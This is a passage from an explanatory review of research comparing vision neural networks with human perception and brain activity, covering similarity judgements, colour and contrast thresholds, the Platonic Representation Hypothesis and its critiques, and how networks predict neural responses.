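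The same matrices improved agreement on two other sets of photographs, which people had arranged on a screen by similarity, so W probably didn't just capture a quirk of the odd-one-out task. The layers evidently already contained much of the information behind human choices but weighted it wrongly, as with the green texture in the example. Some of this information was harder to recover. Networks represented animals and food well but did poorly on triplets that depended on sport or royalty.

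### Different reasons for the same choice

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) looked for the reasons behind 4.7 million human choices and 20 million choices calculated from VGG-16, which a percentage of matching choices does not show. They described each object by a short list of non-negative numbers, called dimensions, fitted so that the lists predicted the choices. Predicting people's choices took 68 dimensions, and predicting the network's took 70.

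Two experts then looked at the photographs with high values on each dimension and rated the dimension as visual (round or green, for example), semantic (related to food or technology), mixed or unclear. They did not know whether the dimension came from people or a network. The dimensions from people were mainly semantic, while VGG-16 had many more visual and mixed ones. Four other networks also showed a visual bias. The bias was smaller in CLIP, which trains on captions.

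Some human and network dimensions looked alike but differed in detail. The best-matched pair had a correlation of 0.80. In one pair that seemed to stand for animals, the human dimension was consistently high for animals, but the network's was low for some animals and high for cages and mesh. To find which dimensions the choices depended on, Mahner and colleagues removed them one at a time and recalculated the probabilities for 10 million triplets. People and the network often made the same choice on the basis of different dimensions, so matching choices are weak evidence that they represent images in the same way.

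The network's visual bias is weaker evidence about human vision than it may seem. People comparing photographs of objects can use everything they know about the objects, including their names and purposes. Mahner and colleagues leave open whether people, like the network, rely mainly on visual properties when they simply recognise an object. People also judged only one photograph of each object, while the network received 13, so its dimensions had to account for more variation within each category. That may have favoured visual dimensions.

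### Training networks towards human similarities

If late layers already contain most of the information, further training might correct the weights. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tried this in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). Human judgements are expensive to collect, so they first adjusted one large vision network to predict people's choices on THINGS. This "teacher" matched 61.7 percent of those choices. They then used it to generate a very large number of judgements on ImageNet photographs, and trained other networks to reproduce its probabilities.

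They also collected a new set of human judgements, called Levels, with three kinds of triplet. The table gives the range of percentage agreement across networks before and after this training.

| Kind of triplet | Before | After | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects from broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
| Objects from within one category | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
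| Objects on either side of a category boundary | 70.4–93.7 | Up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

The largest gains were on the broad comparisons, where the weakest network had done barely better than guessing. Ordinary training teaches a network to tell categories apart, but does little to make it place dogs nearer to fish than to furniture. For example, an ordinary vision transformer represented lizards much like some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After the extra training, its representations of lizards were closer to those of other animals.

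The correct answer is the majority's choice, so a network that predicts the majority well can match it more often than individuals match one another. Agreement above the human figure therefore does not mean that the networks judge similarity better than people do. A second measure, which used response times instead of the answers themselves, supports the result. On the broad triplets, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51.

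The training also improved accuracy in 32 of 40 cases when four networks were given one labelled example per category on ten image sets. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that networks tend to mislabel, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 points. The networks' representations also became much more similar to one another. This is expected when they all imitate one teacher, so it is not evidence that networks converge by themselves.

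### Contrast

Odd-one-out choices concern whole objects. Other researchers have compared networks with people on much simpler properties, such as the faintest pattern a viewer can detect. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, tested 45 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of activations. They gave each encoder a patterned image and a reference image, and measured the angle between the two lists as a share of 180 degrees:

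S = (1/π) arccos(cosine similarity)

S is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction. If an encoder had human-like thresholds, S would be about equal for all patterns that people can only just detect. No encoder met this condition for faint stripes of different widths. DINOv2, which was trained without labels, came closest to people overall and, like them, was most sensitive to stripes of medium width. OpenCLIP, which was trained on captions, had no consistent trend.

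The encoders did better on *masking*, in which one pattern makes a similar pattern on top of it harder to detect. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP roughly matched the rate at which human thresholds rise with the contrast of the background pattern. They also partly matched *contrast constancy*, people's tendency to see clearly visible stripes as equally strong whatever their width. Cai and colleagues suggest that photographs contain many overlapping patterns but few barely visible ones on plain backgrounds, so networks trained on them learn masking more readily than detection.

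These matches somewhat overstate how well the encoders agree with people, because Cai and colleagues tried several measures of difference and kept the one that agreed best with the human data. They also had to assume a viewing distance, and a different distance would shift the results along the frequency scale.

One of their results depends on the input coding. Every encoder was less sensitive in dim images, as people are, but its sensitivity fell faster. The encoders received sRGB values, and sRGB compresses very dark shades. On the screen Cai and colleagues assume, which has a peak luminance of 400 candelas per square metre, a 10 percent increase from a luminance of 100 changes the sRGB value by about 6 codes out of 255, but the same increase from 0.1 changes it by less than a tenth of a code. Part of the drop in sensitivity therefore comes from the coding, before any network processes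 the image. Cai and colleagues suggest that sRGB may also contribute through the training photographs, which are mostly well exposed and contain little information in their dark areas.

### Colour thresholds

On a colour chart, the shades that a person cannot distinguish from a given colour form an ellipse around it. The ellipse's size and direction vary across the chart. Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, looked for such ellipses in about 50 encoders. They used CIEDE2000, the current standard formula for colour difference, to calculate the human ellipse around each of 18 reference colours. They then sampled 250 colours inside each ellipse and 250 outside, gave each colour to the encoder as a plain patch, and measured how far the encoder's activations were from those for the reference colour.

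The encoders' activations also changed faster along some colour directions than others. For several encoders, particularly DINOv2, the direction of slowest change often followed the long axis of the human ellipse. The ellipse's extent matched the activations poorly, since its edge often cut through a region where they were changing rapidly. Ehab and colleagues judged the match in direction from maps and left measuring it to future work.

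For the extent, they took the 250 colours that the encoder placed nearest to the reference and compared them with the 250 inside the ellipse:

overlap = number of colours in both sets / number of colours in either set

The best encoder scored about 0.22 on average, which the paper describes as weak agreement. But a random choice of 250 colours out of 500 would share about 125 with the ellipse, and the two sets together would contain about 375, giving a score of 0.33. Taken literally, 0.22 is worse than chance, which is hard to reconcile with maps that partly follow the ellipses. The procedure may have differed from its description, so the scores are safer for ranking encoders than for judging how far they differ from human judgements.

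The match in direction also needs to be compared with the input. Ehab and colleagues defined the colours in CIELAB and converted them to sRGB. This conversion stretches some directions more than others, by amounts that vary with the colour. Plain distances between sRGB values would therefore have preferred directions even without a network. Measuring the overlap for those distances would show how much of the pattern the encoders add.

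### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Each of these comparisons is between people and a single network. A larger dispute is whether good networks come to represent the world in the same way, whatever their design and input. Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that they do, because a representation that serves many tasks has to capture the same underlying world. If they are right, the input coding should matter less as networks improve.

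Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision networks, those that did well on many tasks were more similar to one another than the weaker ones were. They then compared vision networks with language models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions, which are two very different codings of the same scene. For each pair, a program finds the ten pictures nearest to the picture in the vision network and the ten captions nearest to the caption in the language model. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong or poor agreement.

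They also arranged colours by how often they occur near each other in CIFAR-10 images, and again by how language models represent colour words. Both arrangements resembled CIELAB. A system can therefore recover the broad human arrangement of colours from statistics alone, even if its finest distinctions differ from people's.

Several replies appeared in 2026. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some similarity scores rise with the size of the network even when there is nothing to find. If two layers have d₁ and d₂ unrelated activations of variance 1, the squared covariances between them, measured on n images, add up on average to

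d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

With 1,024 activations in each layer and 1,024 images, the sum is about 1,025 instead of zero. Deeper networks have a further advantage because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and more pairs make a lucky match more likely.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions many times and recalculating the score each time. If 95 percent of the shuffled scores are below τ, the corrected score is (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if that is negative. After the correction, the correlation between a common measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which items are near each other, but find little evidence that the networks converge on the overall arrangement.

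*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions the evidence that vision and language networks place the same items near each other. The original test had only 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, so the ten nearest neighbours of a car might include anything with wheels. With 15 million pairs, the nearest neighbours in the vision network can be cars in the same pose, while those in the language model are captions about the same model of car. The overlap score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. It stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, which suggests that pictures and captions lead to similar broad categories but different fine distinctions.

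*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues confused the distinction between local and global structure with the distinction between relations and distances. After correction, it found that models converge on which items are related at both scales, but converge much less on exact distances. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation, which would preserve distances. It compares Jacobians, which describe responses to small changes, so the two results need not conflict.

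After the replies, there is still good support for shared broad categories but little for a representation shared in full detail. Koepke and colleagues report in passing that agreement between two networks of the same kind, such as two vision networks, did not drop as the collection grew. This is the most relevant finding for image codings, but nearly all vision networks receive RGB values, so their agreement does not show that a network trained on another coding would agree with them.

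### Shared dimensions and the brain

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, tested whether the dimensions that vision networks share with each other are also shared with human brains. They split the activations of many networks into more than 200,000 separate dimensions, then measured how well each could be predicted from other networks and from the brain activity of eight people looking at the same 872 photographs. Dimensions that other networks predicted well also tended to be predicted well by brain activity, with rank correlations of 0.61 for networks that differed only in their starting weights, 0.65 for different architectures and 0.68 for different training tasks. Some of this arises because shared dimensions tend to vary more between images. With that effect removed, the correlations were 0.29, 0.40 and 0.32.

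In each network, fewer than ten shared dimensions were enough to account for most of its similarity to the brain. Most of the other dimensions were unique to one network, even among networks with the same architecture, training images and task.

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) reduced each of 162 vision networks to 50 dimensions and examined what the shared dimensions represent. Online workers labelled a sample of the dimensions by looking at the photographs with the highest values on each. They could make no sense of 78 percent of the least shared dimensions, but only 4 percent of the most shared ones. About 80 percent of the most shared dimensions were semantic or mixed. The more widely shared half of each network's dimensions also predicted human odd-one-out choices better than the other half did (42 percent against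 37 percent).

This fits the visual bias that the earlier study found in VGG-16. The shared dimensions are mostly semantic, but they contribute no more to a network's overall similarities than those that aren't shared. A network with human-like dimensions can therefore still represent the similarities between images quite differently from people.

### More accurate networks and worse predictions

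Other evidence suggests that networks have become less like biological vision as they improved. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared 84 networks with human data on which parts of a photograph matter for recognising the object and how people use those parts. The more accurate networks tended to match people less well.

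Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found a similar trade-off in monkeys. They used the activations of 135 networks to predict the responses of neurons in inferotemporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy predicted the responses less well. The most accurate networks responded strongly to backgrounds, whereas the neurons responded mainly to faces, other objects and things associated with faces.

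The recordings came from only 95 neurons in two monkeys, each of which saw 14 photographs, and the researchers had placed the electrodes in regions that respond to faces. In one of their examples, a network with 84.9 percent accuracy predicted the responses as well as one with 74.3 percent, which is a lack of progress rather than the decline described in the headline. However, they found the same trade-off in three public sets of recordings with 104 networks, so the evidence does not come from these two monkeys alone. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) makes the same claim in its title.

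Accurate networks need not have this mismatch. The same group developed a "neural harmonizer", an extra training term that penalises a network for relying on parts of a photograph other than those people find important. Linsley and colleagues trained six networks this way, and these six predicted the neurons' responses better than any of the other networks. Fel and colleagues report that the method also raised accuracy.

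Chen and Bonner's result is compatible with this trade-off, despite seeming to contradict it, because the two studies predict in opposite directions. Chen and Bonner predict a network's dimensions from brain activity, whereas Linsley and colleagues predict neurons' responses from a network. A network could have a few dimensions that every brain shares and still lack much of what the neurons encode. Mahner and colleagues found no relation between a network's ImageNet accuracy and how widely other networks share its dimensions (rank correlation −0.04). Gains in accuracy may therefore come largely from the part of the representation that networks do not share.

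### From coding to representation

A network that does well on images that look bizarre to people does not necessarily represent the world in a bizarre way. Its early layers may undo the coding, as the first layer of a fully connected network can do with shuffled pixels.

Huh and colleagues give a more general argument. They consider an ideal learner that judges whether two observations occurred close together in time. It does best when its representation f satisfies

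⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together, and P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of each occurring at all. If two views of a street occur together four times as often as they would if they were independent, the logarithm of P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)) is log 4, or 1.39. A lossless recoding changes the numbers that represent each image but not how often the images occur together, so the value is 1.39 for RGB, YCbCr and shuffled pixels, and the ideal learner arrives at the same similarities from all three.

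The argument assumes unlimited data and a learner that reaches the best solution. Neither condition held for the convolutional networks trained on flipped CIFAR-10 images, which lost accuracy even though the flip was lossless. An odd coding can therefore affect a real network, but whether it has done so must be measured. The argument does not apply to a lossy recoding, because images that become identical after recoding can no longer have different representations.

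Inferring the same representation from the same coding is no safer than the reverse. Most dimensions of Chen and Bonner's networks with different starting weights were specific to one network, though all the networks received the same images in the same coding. The extra training on human similarity judgements moved lizards away from plants without changing the input coding. Late-layer model metamers also differ between networks that receive the same RGB values. People and networks could therefore represent the same photograph differently for reasons unrelated to how the file stores colour.

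The experiments on colour codings and DCT coefficients mostly measured only accuracy. To support a conclusion about representations, an experimenter would have to train several networks on each coding, compare their layers on the same photographs, and check whether networks with different codings differ more than networks with the same coding. Suppose two networks trained on RGB share, on average, six of each photograph's ten nearest neighbours, and so do two networks trained on DCT coefficients. If an RGB network and a DCT network also share six, the comparison shows no effect of the coding at that layer. If they share only three, the coding probably did affect the layer, provided that the networks are about equally accurate and the researchers have corrected the scores for chance.

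*Model stitching* would add a functional test. It joins the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another, with a small trainable layer between them. If the early layers of a DCT network worked well with the later layers of an RGB network, this would suggest that the early layers had turned the coefficients into something the RGB network can use. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi used the method in 2015, as Huh and colleagues describe, and found that early layers were more interchangeable than later ones, but they compared networks trained on different photographs, not on different codings.

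Comparing the RGB network or the DCT network with people requires human judgements of the same photographs, such as odd-one-out choices. The two networks could differ from each other and still match these judgements equally well.

Even a close match would not show what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on correlation cannot solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. A dimension that is high for both animals and cages could stand for "animal" and sometimes be wrong, or it could stand for "animal or cage". The paper calls for studying how a system uses its representations in a task. Changing the photographs is one way to begin. In the VGG-16 study, Mahner and colleagues altered the colour, shape and background of objects, and the dimensions that seemed to stand for those properties mostly rose or fell as predicted.
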